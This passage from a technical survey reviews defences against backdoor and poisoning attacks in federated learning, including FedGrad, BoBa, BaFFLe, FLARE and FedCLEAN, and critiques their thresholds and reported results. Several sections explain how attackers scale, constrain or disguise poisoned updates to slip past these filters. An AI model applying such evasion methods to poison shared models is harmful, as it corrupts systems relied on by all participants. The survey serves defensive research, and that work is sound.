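| No defence | 100% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filtering only | 0.0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter stops a simple backdoor completely but barely works against one with 13 phases, where it lowers BA by one percentage point. An appendix to the paper describes filtering as still effective at four phases, but the 30.4% hardly supports this. Clipping works better against complex backdoors than simple ones, because complex backdoors need large updates, which the server shrinks more.

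Combining the filter with clipping works better than their separate results suggest. At 13 phases, clipping alone leaves BA at 11.5%, and adding the filter, which seems to have no effect by itself, lowers it to 1.1%. This may be because the filter works on some devices and clipping on the others, so each has a poor average alone but together they cover nearly all nine devices.

On images, clipping seems to be mostly responsible for removing the backdoor. In the CIFAR-10 test, where the backdoor makes the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds, *DeepSight* reduced BA from 100% to 0%. With a PMR of 20%, a server that accepted every model would also get the reported NPV of 80%, and the paper gives no precision for this test, so the filter apparently flagged nothing. On MNIST, however, its precision and NPV were both 100%.

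The intrusion detector had a similar result for one device, a gateway that collects sensor readings. The filter accepted all the poisoned models, and BA still fell from 100% to 0%. Rieger and colleagues explain that most of these models had slightly more exceedances than the cut-off of 29, but the average they give is 27.75, so either the number or the explanation is incomplete.

They also tested the case in which every client's data contain a single label, using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a PMR of 20%. The filter flagged no models, poisoned or honest. This follows from the definitions. If nearly every model has one exceedance, the median is one and the cut-off is one half, and every model has at least one exceedance because its largest share always counts as one. BA still dropped from 100% to 0%, and MA was 91.9%, compared with 92.2% without an attack.

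A client with one label therefore looks suspicious among varied clients and normal among similar ones, but either way its label count is weak evidence of whether it is malicious.

In these experiments, clipping and filtering compensate for each other's weaknesses, but the attacks are fairly short, often ten or twenty rounds. The continual-learning study by Wang and colleagues found that the small effects of poisoned updates that get past a defense can add up over thousands of rounds. A filter that accepts every poisoned model at a PDR of 5% leaves clipping as the only protection against this buildup.

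### Comparing clients by their output-layer gradients

Later defences drop the random inputs and use only the output layer's parameters. Jebreel and colleagues focus on label flipping, in which attackers relabel examples from a source class as a target class. On those examples, honest clients train the model to raise the source class's probability, while attackers train it to lower it. As training converges, the errors at the other output neurons shrink, but the two groups still push the source and target neurons in opposite directions. The defence estimates which two classes are involved, clusters clients by the gradients of those two neurons, and filters out suspicious clusters.

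Choosing the right neurons matters because most of the output layer is unrelated to the attack. *FL-Defender* (2022), which studies both backdoors and label flipping, warns that the many unrelated gradients in this layer can still hide the attack. Attackers and honest clients change the unrelated neurons in similar ways, so their updates can look alike when a defence compares whole layers.

*FedGrad* (Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on similarity between attackers' output-layer gradients. Attackers share an objective, so their gradients should resemble one another, while those of honest clients with non-IID data should differ. This reasoning depends on attackers using a high poisoned data rate (PDR), and the CIFAR-10 experiments use 33%.

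*FedGrad* has two filters. The soft filter gives each client a score based on its output-layer weights $W_i$, the round's average weights $\bar{W}$ and the average gradient $\bar{\nabla}$:

$$cs_i = \frac{(W_i - \bar{W})\cdot\bar{\nabla}}{\lVert W_i - \bar{W}\rVert\,\lVert\bar{\nabla}\rVert}$$

The server rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, averages each client's score with its scores from earlier rounds, and flags every client whose average is above 0.5 or the median, whichever is lower. Because this threshold is never above the median, the filter flags at least about half of the clients in every round, even if there are no attackers.

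After the early rounds, when honest models have begun to converge, the server also applies the hard filter. For each label, it adds up the gradients of the neuron's weights, then measures how similar these sums and the bias gradients are for each pair of clients. (One formula in the paper sets the bias gradients of all incorrect labels to zero, which contradicts the paper's own text and the derivation by Jebreel and colleagues, in which they equal $p_j$.) The server then uses K-means to split the clients into two clusters. It assumes that the client whose model is closest to its nearest neighbours is honest, and flags everyone in the other cluster.

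Both filters flag many honest clients, so the server also keeps a trust score that can override a flag. A client receives 0.25 for each round in which the filters flag it and 1 for every other round, and the server ignores the flag if the client's average exceeds 0.75. This exempts any client flagged in fewer than a third of the rounds, including a malicious client that behaves honestly most of the time.

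Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts on CIFAR-10 against an edge-case attack, which uses rare inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. The rates are averages over 100 rounds:

| Part of the defence | TPR | TNR | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft filter | 95% | 64% | 48.2% |
| Hard filter | 68% | 65% | 76.0% |
| Either filter | 100% | 57% | 3.0% |
| Either filter, with trust score | 100% | 70% | 2.5% |

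The soft filter caught 95% of the poisoned models but still left BA at 48.2%, so missing even a few can be enough for the attack to work. The complete system caught all of them but also discarded 30% of the honest models. At the default PMR of 25%, its precision would be about 53%, so nearly half of the clients it excluded would be honest. The abstract's claim of almost 100% correct detection holds only for malicious clients.

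The soft filter's errors come mostly from its threshold. Each round has ten clients, 2.5 of them attackers on average, and the filter has to flag at least five. If it catches 95% of the attackers, its other flags fall on about 35% of the honest clients. The measured rate was 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their defence with *DeepSight* using published numbers, because no public code was available. Their defence had a BA of 5.1% and an MA of 84.6%, against 7.1% and 80.5% for *DeepSight*. The undefended models in the two papers had a BA of 71.4% and 53.1%, so the experiments were not equivalent, and a difference of two percentage points in BA does not settle which defence is better.

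*FedBlock* (2024), which runs federated learning on a blockchain, reuses the sums by label. It also cautions that clients with similar sums can have different gradients, since many different sets of weight changes add up to the same total.

### Judging clients against others with the same labels

An honest client with few labels causes trouble because the server compares it with clients whose data are different. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, therefore estimate each client's labels first and compare it only with clients that hold some of the same ones. Their indicator for label $j$ is the negative sum of the gradients of neuron $j$'s weights:

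$$I_j = \sum_{x}\left(y_j(x) - p_j(x)\right)\sum_{r} h_r(x)$$

With ReLU the activations $h_r(x)$ are never negative, so examples of label $j$ push $I_j$ up and examples of other labels push it down. The update energies lose this sign. Suppose a client of the untrained four-label network holds equal numbers of labels 1 and 2, with similar activations for both. The average errors are −0.25 for labels 1 and 2 and 0.25 for labels 3 and 4. All four neurons change equally in absolute terms, as if the client held every label, but $I_j$ is positive only for labels 1 and 2.

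The server uses these indicators to decide which labels each client has enough data for, and it forms one group of clients per label. A client with several labels can belong to several groups. An attacker could exploit this by appearing to hold every label, so *BoBa* limits both the size of a group and the number of groups that a client can join. Within each group, every client then votes for the one whose update points in the most similar direction. If client $i$ receives $K_i$ votes in total, its weight in the average is

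$$T_i = \frac{e^{K_i}}{\sum_k e^{K_k}}$$

This method weakens updates rather than strictly filtering them, although the exponential weighting comes close to a strict filter because a client with four votes has about 55 times the weight of a client with none.

Jiang and colleagues ran the system for 60 rounds with 50 clients, ten of them in each round. Each client held between five and seven of ten classes, and the share of malicious clients varied at random between 0% and 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the *BadNets* attack had a BA of 82.8% without a defence and 0% with it, and MA stayed at 90.3%. They claim a BA below 0.1% in the abstract, but their CIFAR-10 results include values up to 0.9%. They report no TPR or TNR, so readers can't tell how often honest clients lost their influence.

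The experiments also don't fully test the hardest case, where only one honest client holds a rare label and its group has no other client to compare it with. A client with five classes shares several of them with most of the others. Jiang and colleagues varied the skew up to a setting they call fully non-IID and found little effect on BA, but each client in that setting received 20 blocks of data, which can still cover several classes.

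### Testing ten numbers per client

*Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, 2025) inspects only the constants of the output layer, known as biases. It compares an honest and a malicious client's updates to an image classifier with 536,768 weights and 842 biases. On IID data, the two updates differed clearly in the output layer's ten biases. This fits the update rule, which raises the bias for the attacker's label unusually far and lowers the bias for the class it replaces unusually far.

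Their method, Bias Outlier Detection, computes four statistics of each client's final-layer bias changes: the minimum, the maximum, the standard deviation and the skewness (a measure of how lopsided the values are). The server accepts a client if all of the following hold:

- its minimum is above the 75th percentile of the round's minimums;
- its maximum is below the median of the maximums;
- its standard deviation or its skewness is below the median for that statistic.

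As printed, the condition on the minimum rejects about three quarters of all clients, whether or not any are malicious. Its stated purpose is to exclude clients with abnormally large negative changes, which suggests that the 25th percentile was intended. Even with that threshold, the condition on the maximum would reject at least half of all clients.

The paper's other settings also suggest that the experiments did not follow the printed rule exactly. A hybrid version passes the accepted updates to an existing defence, Robust Learning Rate. For each weight, this defence adds up the signs of the clients' updates and reverses the direction of learning if the agreement is below a threshold, which Wilkerson and colleagues set to four for ten clients. The printed rule accepts at most three of ten clients, and three signs cannot add up to four, so the server would reverse the direction of learning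 for every weight and the model would not learn. The hybrid reached an MA of 74.2% on CIFAR-10, so either the percentile or the threshold must have been different.

With ten clients, one of them malicious, and IID data, the results were as follows:

| Dataset and network | BA, no defence | BA, bias test | MA, no defence | MA, bias test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet-style | 91.0% | 8.3% | 79.5% | 73.7% |
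| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 43.2% | 12.4% | 85.1% | 77.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-style | 100% | 0.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |

The backdoor mostly disappears, but on CIFAR-10 the model loses six or seven percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Discarding many honest updates would cause such a loss. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that their method produces false positives but report neither TPR nor TNR.

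The bias test has more difficulty with non-IID data. On handwritten digits split among 3,383 writers, with about 33 clients in a round, the bias changes of malicious and honest clients overlapped much more. The test still kept BA at 0.8% when 10% of clients were malicious, but BA rose to 98.7% when 30% were. Robust Learning Rate also failed at 30%, with a BA of 99.9%. Combining the two methods kept BA to 1.5%, with an MA of 93.2%. The bias test alone lets too many attackers through, but it probably removes enough of them for the honest clients to win the vote on each weight.

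All of these methods inspect a layer chosen in advance, the output layer. *FedSurrogate* (2026) criticises such fixed choices, along with the high false-positive rates of existing defences. In each round, it measures how much the clients' updates differ in direction at each layer, then clusters the clients using only the layers where these differences are most informative.

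## Can per-label predictions on real data expose a backdoor?

With labelled examples, a tester can count a model's mistakes, which isn't possible with the random inputs *DeepSight* uses to compute Division Differences. A backdoor barely changes the total number of mistakes, but it may change how they are spread across labels. For example, if an attacker trains a model to classify certain cars as birds, the model may also start to classify a few ordinary cars as birds. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) bases its defence on this side effect. Clients look for it in their own data, and they test only the merged global model, so the server can keep using secure aggregation.

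### Counting mistakes label by label

Suppose a client has 400 test images, 100 for each of four labels. The previous global model misclassifies 40 of them and the new one 42, so accuracy falls only from 90.0% to 89.5%. The client sorts the mistakes in two ways, by the true label of the image and by the label that the model wrongly gave it:

| Number of images | Car | Truck | Bird | Frog | Total |
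|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With this label but misclassified, old model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| With this label but misclassified, new model | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 42 |
| Wrongly given this label, old model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrongly given this label, new model | 8 | 9 | 17 | 8 | 42 |

The new model takes nine cars for birds, and small improvements on the other labels almost hide this in the total. For each label $y$, Andreina and colleagues record the two changes from the old model $f$ to the new model $f'$ on the client's data $D$:

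$$v^s_y = \text{err}_D(f)^{y \to *} - \text{err}_D(f')^{y \to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \text{err}_D(f)^{* \to y} - \text{err}_D(f')^{* \to y}$$

The first error is the share of the data that belongs to $y$ but that the model misclassifies, and the second is the share that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. In the example, the vector is (−8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, −7, 2) when counted in images. With ten labels, the vector has 20 entries.

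Honest rounds also change these numbers a little, so the client compares the newest vector with those of earlier rounds. It uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Let $N_k(a)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $a$, and $d_k(b)$ the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The density around $a$ and its LOF are

$$\rho(a) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \max\left(d_k(b), \lVert a-b \rVert\right)\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{LOF}_k(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \frac{\rho(b)}{\rho(a)}$$

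An LOF near 1 means the point's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours', and an LOF well above 1 means the point is isolated. The example vector has a length of about 11.6. If the earlier vectors lie close to zero and about 3 apart, its LOF is roughly 4.

Because the measure is relative, a client whose error rates vary widely automatically tolerates larger changes. This helps when datasets are small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each client had about 500 images, or 50 per label, so one extra mistake raised the error rate on that label by two percentage points.

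### Voting on a whole round

In each round, the server picks ten clients at random as validation clients. It sends them the new global model and the last $\ell+1$ accepted models, where $\ell$ is the look-back window. Each validation client computes the changes between consecutive models and votes to reject if the LOF of the newest change exceeds the average for recent accepted changes. If at least $q$ of them vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

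The server therefore accepts or rejects the whole round. If it draws ten clients at random per round, a single poisoned update can waste the work of nine honest clients, and the server does not learn which client sent it. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that an attacker could block training by poisoning the global model every round. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, about two thirds of the rounds include at least one attacker. A perfect detector would reject all of these rounds if every attacker poisoned its update.

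Malicious validation clients can also lie about what they find. In experiments by Andreina and colleagues, up to half of the validation clients overlooked a poisoned model. They calculate that the vote can then tolerate at most three malicious clients out of ten. The usual assumption of an honest majority, which they make, would allow four.

### What the experiments measured

Andreina and colleagues ran tests on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. They split both datasets with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, and ten clients trained in each round. One attacker used model replacement to insert the striped-wall backdoor on CIFAR-10, where none of the validation clients had pictures that would trigger it. On FEMNIST, the attacker relabelled an entire class, which is much easier to notice because every client with examples of that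 class can see the errors.

With $q = 5$ and only clients voting, the results depended heavily on the look-back window. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server:

| Look-back window $\ell$ | CIFAR-10, clean rounds rejected | CIFAR-10, poisoned rounds missed | FEMNIST, clean rounds rejected | FEMNIST, poisoned rounds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% | 100% |
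| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% | 0% | 0–10% |

The headline result, 100% detection with fewer than 5% false alarms, is for a window of 20. Andreina and colleagues chose this value after seeing these results, but a server in practice would have to choose it without knowing the attack. The sample is also small, with three poisoned rounds in each of five runs per setting. Even with all 15 detected, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Because the percentages count rounds, readers cannot compare them directly with the TPR and TNR of a filter that judges individual models.

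The experiments do show that having several clients vote reduces the number of clean rounds rejected. When the server voted alone on CIFAR-10, using its own share of the data, it also caught every attack at a window of 20 but rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds. Adding the clients' votes reduced this to between 2.9% and 4.3%.

The method needs a history of mostly clean rounds. The main CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST tests started from a stable model, which on CIFAR-10 had trained for 10,000 clean rounds, and ran 20 more clean rounds before switching on the defence. In another test, the model trained from scratch and the defence started at about round 530, after the attacker had poisoned rounds 100 and 300. Those early backdoors faded quickly, and the defence missed only one of the later attacks, on FEMNIST. Each validation client also has to download the history, which is about 200 MB for a window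 of 20 models at 10 MB each, although compression could reduce this to about 20 MB.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the defence and submits only updates that pass the check on its own data, but who can't run the check on other clients' data. The defence caught all of these attacks on CIFAR-10 when the server and clients voted together. When only the clients voted, it missed 11.1% of them in one data split and none in the others. The reported miss rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each was probably measured over about nine poisoned rounds, and 11.1% would be one missed round.

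### Testing small groups of updates

*Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier client-side check that avoids rejecting whole rounds. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and sends each group's model to a few clients that did not contribute to it. These clients measure the model's accuracy on each label and report the labels on which it performs much worse than the current global model. In the example used to estimate overhead, 50 updates form ten groups of five, and three clients test each group.

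The server then reduces the weight of suspicious groups. If $r \geq 1$ of the $e$ clients testing a group report a problem, its weight is

$$c = \max\left(0,\; v\left[1 - \left(\frac{2(r-1)}{e-2}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

with $v = 0.5$. With three clients, one report halves the weight of the group and two reports remove it. (The formula presumably applies only after the first report, since with $r = 0$ it would also remove a group that nobody had reported.) For non-IID data, each client first tells the server which labels it has enough examples of, so that the server can choose suitable testers. This reveals something about the client's private data.

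The check works mainly because it interferes with scaling. An attacker who expects the server to average 50 updates multiplies their own update by 50. In a group of five, that moves the group's model ten times too far, and the model's accuracy collapses. If the attacker multiplies by five instead, the group's model looks normal, but averaging it with the nine other groups' models dilutes the backdoor tenfold. Attackers avoid this problem when there are enough of them that they don't need to scale their updates.

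Zhao and colleagues tested label flipping on MNIST and a network-intrusion dataset and, on CIFAR-10, backdoors triggered by features such as green paint or racing stripes. When one of ten groups carried the backdoor, a weight of 0.75 did not stop the attack. A weight of 0.5 reduced BA to about 15%, and two reports reduced it to about 10%. These results assume a client has already reported the group. The paper gives no overall TPR or TNR, so it is unclear how often clients would notice the backdoor.

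### When ordinary predictions stay the same

Both client-side checks depend on the attack causing mistakes on ordinary inputs. The attacker aims to leave every ordinary prediction unchanged. If an attack fully achieved this, the error counts would match those of a clean round, and no look-back window or voting threshold could separate the two. Real attacks only approximate this goal, so detection depends on whether they still cause enough mistakes to notice.

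Rieger and colleagues argue that per-label predictions are not enough to expose a backdoor, because attackers will always try to make the final predictions look normal. They tested *BaFFLe* on CIFAR-10 against constrain-and-scale, an attack in which the malicious client adds a penalty to its training objective to keep the poisoned model close to ordinary ones. Backdoor accuracy reached 80% despite the defense. Their own method, in which clients also inspect the hidden layers, caught every poisoned model in the same setting.

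Rieger and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran this test under conditions unfavourable to *BaFFLe*. They started from round 100 and allowed 30 clean rounds for the history. A model still changes quickly at that stage, and Andreina and colleagues had switched on their defence no earlier than about round 530. The failure may therefore reflect an immature model as much as a well-hidden backdoor. Andreina and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison independently.

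Zhao and colleagues' check did even worse in the main comparison by Rieger and colleagues. BA was 100% with the check and 80% without any defence, while MA hardly changed. With nine of the 20 clients malicious, a random panel of three would have a malicious majority about 42% of the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from unnoticed backdoors and how much, if any, came from false reports.

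A count of mistakes ignores how confident the model is. If the probability of the correct label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction stays the same, but the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Kabir and colleagues use the loss because it is more sensitive. For each label, a validation client computes how much the average loss changes from the previous global model to the one being tested. Each tested model combines several clients' updates, which makes it harder to reconstruct anyone's training data. The server ranks these models by their worst label and keeps the updates used in the best ones, so it does not have to discard the whole round.

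### Searching for inputs on which models disagree

Another approach is to change the test inputs until the models' predictions differ. Software engineers call this differential testing: they run several programs that should behave alike on the same input and investigate any disagreement. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection*, apply it to individual client models. The server needs only a few real images, 20 in most of their experiments. For each label it repeats these steps 20 times:

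1. Run every client's model on the images with that label and average each model's predicted probabilities.
2. Compress each average to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the models differ most.
3. Split the models into two clusters with k-means.
4. Change the pixels slightly to move the centres of the two clusters further apart.

Each model in the larger cluster then gets a score of twice that cluster's standard deviation, and each model in the smaller cluster gets a score equal to the distance between the two clusters' centres. The server averages each model's scores over the labels and looks for outliers.

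The outlier test uses the median absolute deviation. Let $q_i$ be the distance of model $i$'s score from the median score, and $m_1$ the median of these distances. Models with $q_i \leq m_1$ pass. If the others make up a share $s$ of the round, the server divides their distances by

$$m_2 = (1-s)\,m_1 + s \cdot \text{median}\{q_i : q_i > m_1\}$$

and flags a model if the result exceeds 3.

When all the test images have the same label, every model in the larger cluster has the same score, so $m_1 = 0$, and the smaller cluster's result under this rule is $1/s$, however far apart the clusters are. In a round of ten, the server therefore flags a smaller cluster of one, two or three models even if the gap is tiny and nobody is malicious, but never flags a cluster of four. Attackers who make up a third or more of the round would escape detection, although Kim and colleagues assume only that most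 clients are honest.

Their experiments stayed far below that limit. Between one and three of 50 clients were malicious, and ten took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, with a backdoor that turned unusual cars into aeroplanes, the results were:

| Malicious clients out of 50 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean BA, no defence | 14.9% | 17.9% | 24.8% |
| Mean BA, with defence | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
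| Highest BA, no defence | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Highest BA, with defence | 10.5% | 11.9% | 15.5% |
| Final MA, no defence | 89.1% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Final MA, with defence | 89.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Kim and colleagues report that the defence caught every poisoned model and flagged less than 7% of honest ones, though that share rose to 8.9% when the test images covered only one label. The mean BA understates the danger of having no defence, because a single attacker takes part in only about one round in five. The highest BA, measured after the model had reached 85% accuracy, shows the defence's benefit more clearly. If the filter missed nothing, the remaining BA of 10% to 16% is probably ordinary misclassification. The test used variations of only 15 pictures, so each picture accounts for almost seven percentage points.

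The result depends on both the outlier test and the generated images. A standard version of the test with separate deviations above and below the median missed every poisoned model, and a version with a single deviation flagged 23% of benign models. With 20 images from all ten labels, mean BA also varied, from 0.41% in one experiment to 5.34% in another with nearly identical settings, although the average given in the abstract is below 4%.

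Kim and colleagues say that the server needs only the models' outputs, so the weights could stay encrypted. But changing the pixels requires the gradient of those outputs, and a server without the weights would have to estimate it through repeated queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so testing each one separately would take thousands of queries per image at every step.

The attackers in these tests also scaled up their updates, by a factor of ten when there was one attacker in the round. A model that has moved ten times as far as usual may give unusual predictions whether or not it contains a backdoor, so the experiments do not show that the generated images would reveal a backdoor in an unscaled update. Honest clients' models could also disagree because their training data differ. Kim and colleagues speculate that poisoning separates models more than these differences do, but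 they tested this only with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, where most clients still have examples of most labels.

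## What do the activations of a chosen layer show?

A prediction reflects only a small part of what a network computes. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the penultimate layer has 512 neurons, and for CIFAR-10 the output layer turns their activations into ten scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the scores depend on at most ten directions in a 512-dimensional space. The activations can change along the other 502 dimensions without changing any score. If a backdoor causes such changes on ordinary inputs, a server that reads the penultimate layer may detect them even though no test of predictions can.

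### Distances between sets of activations

In *FLARE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) observed that the penultimate-layer activations of a poisoned model tend to differ from those of benign models, even when the attacker keeps its weights very close to theirs. On Fashion-MNIST, in each of three classes, the activations of benign models followed one distribution and those of poisoned models followed another.

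The server needs a small set of test inputs, for example ten, which one or more trusted clients can supply. It runs every submitted model on these $m$ inputs and compares each pair of models by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let $r_a$ be the first model's activations for input $a$, and $s_a$ the second model's. The usual estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} k(r_a, r_b) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} k(s_a, s_b) - \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{a,b} k(r_a, s_b)$$

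where $k$ is a similarity function. A common choice is $k(r,s) = e^{-\lVert r-s \rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms measure how alike the activations are within each model, and the third how alike they are across the two.

MMD² compares two models' sets of activations and ignores which input produced which activation. For example, suppose a layer has a single neuron and there are two test inputs. If one model's activations are 0 and 1 and the other's are 2 and 3, MMD² is 0.80 + 0.80 − 0.44, or about 1.16. If the second model's activations are instead 1 and 0, MMD² is exactly zero, although the two models respond differently to both inputs. A backdoor is unlikely to swap two responses this neatly, but the server still discards information it has about which activation belongs to which input.

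The server then finds each client's nearest neighbours by MMD and counts how often each client appears among the neighbours of the others. A high count earns a high trust score $c_i$, which becomes the client's weight in the average:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_i c_i\left(L_i^t - G^t\right)$$

*BoBa* uses a similar vote, based on the directions of the updates.

The honest majority assumed in *FLARE* helps only if each client votes for enough neighbours. Suppose a round has six honest clients with similar models and four attackers whose models resemble one another, and each client's votes go to its five nearest neighbours. The honest clients vote for each other, so each gets at least five votes. Each attacker votes for the other three attackers, and its other two votes go to honest clients, so no attacker gets more than three. If each client voted only for its single nearest neighbour, the attackers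 would get as many votes on average as the honest clients.

Wang and colleagues test the trust scores on both main kinds of attack, using two backdoors and two untargeted attacks, which try to lower the global model's overall accuracy. They report that the scores reduce attack success more than existing defences do. Their main result is attack success rather than a TPR because the method weakens updates instead of filtering them. In the backdoor attacks, the attacker penalises the distance between its weights and benign weights, but its activations can still differ from benign ones.

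### Comparing how models group their inputs

In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the information that MMD loses by recording how far apart a model places each pair of test inputs. They use the models' output vectors and no hidden layer, although they describe this as a comparison of representations.

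The server runs each model on 100 clean test examples per label. For every pair of examples it computes the cosine distance between the two output vectors, and the results form a matrix that describes how the model groups its inputs. With ten labels there are 1,000 examples and 499,500 distinct pairs. The distance between two clients is then one minus the correlation between their matrices:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})(v_i - \bar{v})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2}\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar{v})^2}}$$

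where $u$ and $v$ list the pairwise distances for the two models.

With one picture each of a car, a truck and a bird, there are three pairs:

| Model | Car–truck | Car–bird | Truck–bird | Distance from the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Honest, all distances larger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Poisoned, cars drawn towards birds | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

A uniform shift or stretch doesn't change the correlation, so the two honest models count as identical. The poisoned model differs because its activations for the car have moved towards those for the bird, even though all three models might still classify the car correctly.

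The server uses the local outlier factor (LOF) to find isolated clients. *BaFFLe* applies the same density measure to successive global models. Each client's LOF is calculated using a neighbourhood of half the clients still under examination. The server removes every client with an LOF above 1.5, then recalculates and repeats until none exceeds that limit. Repetition helps against several attackers because those close to one another look less isolated, and removing some makes the others easier to detect.

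A local outlier factor (LOF) threshold of 1.5 can miss backdoored models when clients' data differ or attackers are numerous. A second version of the procedure therefore lowers the threshold to the average LOF of the clients that are further than average from the others. The lower threshold would flag honest clients in a round without attackers, so the server uses it only if the mean distance of the more distant clients exceeds a bound. Zhang and colleagues set this bound from the distances between honest clients in the first rounds of training, when they expect no attack, so an attacker who starts early could corrupt it.

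The main experiments used ten clients, with none to four of them malicious, and five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two collections of text, AG News and Yahoo Answers. The data were either IID or split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9. The PDR was 20% for images and 5% for text, and the attack took place in round 10, 20 or 30. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

| Data | TPR | TNR |
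|---|---|---|
| IID | 100% | 98.6% |
| Non-IID | 99.4% | 98.4% |

According to counts derived from the detailed scores in the appendix, the detector missed one of 300 poisoned models across all settings, on non-IID CIFAR-10, and flagged 15 of 1,200 honest ones. In the 30 settings without attackers, it flagged one of 300 honest clients. An older defence that judges weight updates by an autoencoder's reconstruction error flagged about a quarter of honest clients in the same tests.

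The image experiments are an easier test than they look, because honest clients trained for five passes over their data and attackers for ten. Longer training alone can move a model away from the others, so the backdoor may not account for all of the separation. In the text experiments, every client made one pass and the detector did at least as well, which suggests that training length is not the whole explanation. But the text backdoor was less well hidden. Zhang and colleagues note that it changed the error rates on clean validation data more clearly than the image backdoors did.

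The tests also covered clients that attack in every round instead of once. With four malicious clients out of ten, backdoor accuracy (BA) stayed at or below 2.6% on images and 4.9% on text. On CIFAR-10, the detector also caught every semantic backdoor, including the one triggered by striped walls.

### Sabotage and the reconstruction of activations

*FedCLEAN* (Ben Ghali, Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) is a defence that inspects hidden layers, but it covers only attackers who want to ruin the model and leaves backdoors to future work. Its test uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, given a label, and then reconstructs it. After training on the activations of normal models, the autoencoder should reconstruct similar activations well and unusual ones badly.

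The preparation takes place before federated training begins:

1. The server copies the initial global model and trains the copy on 250 labelled test examples. (The paper calls them a "trigger set", but they have nothing to do with a backdoor's trigger.)
2. After ten passes it starts to save the copy's activations on these examples, and does so for ten more passes. This turns a small dataset into a larger collection of activations.
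3. It centres and rescales the saved activations and trains the autoencoder to reconstruct them.

In every round, the server runs the submitted models on the same 250 examples. From each client's activations it subtracts the geometric median of all clients' activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them, and then it maps the results to values between 0 and 1. The score of client $i$ is the autoencoder's mean squared error $\epsilon_i$ in reconstructing these values.

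The server sorts the clients by error and accepts the lowest. It keeps accepting the next client until the gap between two neighbours in the list reaches

$$\delta = \lambda\left(\max_i \epsilon_i - \min_i \epsilon_i\right)$$

with $\lambda = 0.3$, and rejects everyone above that gap. If no gap is large enough, it accepts the whole round. An earlier version of the defence, FedCAM, rejected every client with an error above the mean, and so discarded 47% to 49% of honest clients when nobody was attacking.

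The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, and 50 clients in each round. One split used a Dirichlet parameter of 1. In the other, each client held examples of only two classes, and the formula for the dataset sizes gives between 39 and 686 images per client. The filter caught every attacker in all 16 combinations of dataset, split and attack, and rejected no honest client. Without attackers it rejected between 0.04% and 0.68% of honest clients. Accuracy on MNIST with two classes per client was as follows:

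| Attack | No defence | FedCLEAN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 18.3% | 84.9% |
| The same constant sent for every weight | 11.3% | 92.8% |
| Update reversed | 11.3% | 92.2% |
| Update scaled up tenfold | 12.0% | 91.9% |

The 84.9% accuracy is odd because it should be close to the accuracy in the other rows if the filter removed every attacker and no honest client. Ben Ghali and colleagues attribute such differences to the random assignment of examples to clients, which would mean that the accuracy from a single run can be off by eight percentage points.

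The gap rule is more likely to reject honest clients when there are fewer clients. With four clients, the largest of the three gaps is always at least a third of the range, so the server rejects someone in every round. With ten honest clients whose errors are spread uniformly at random over the range, some gap would reach 30% of the range in about half of all rounds. With 50 clients, this almost never happens. The low false-alarm rates are therefore weak evidence of how the rule would perform in smaller federations.

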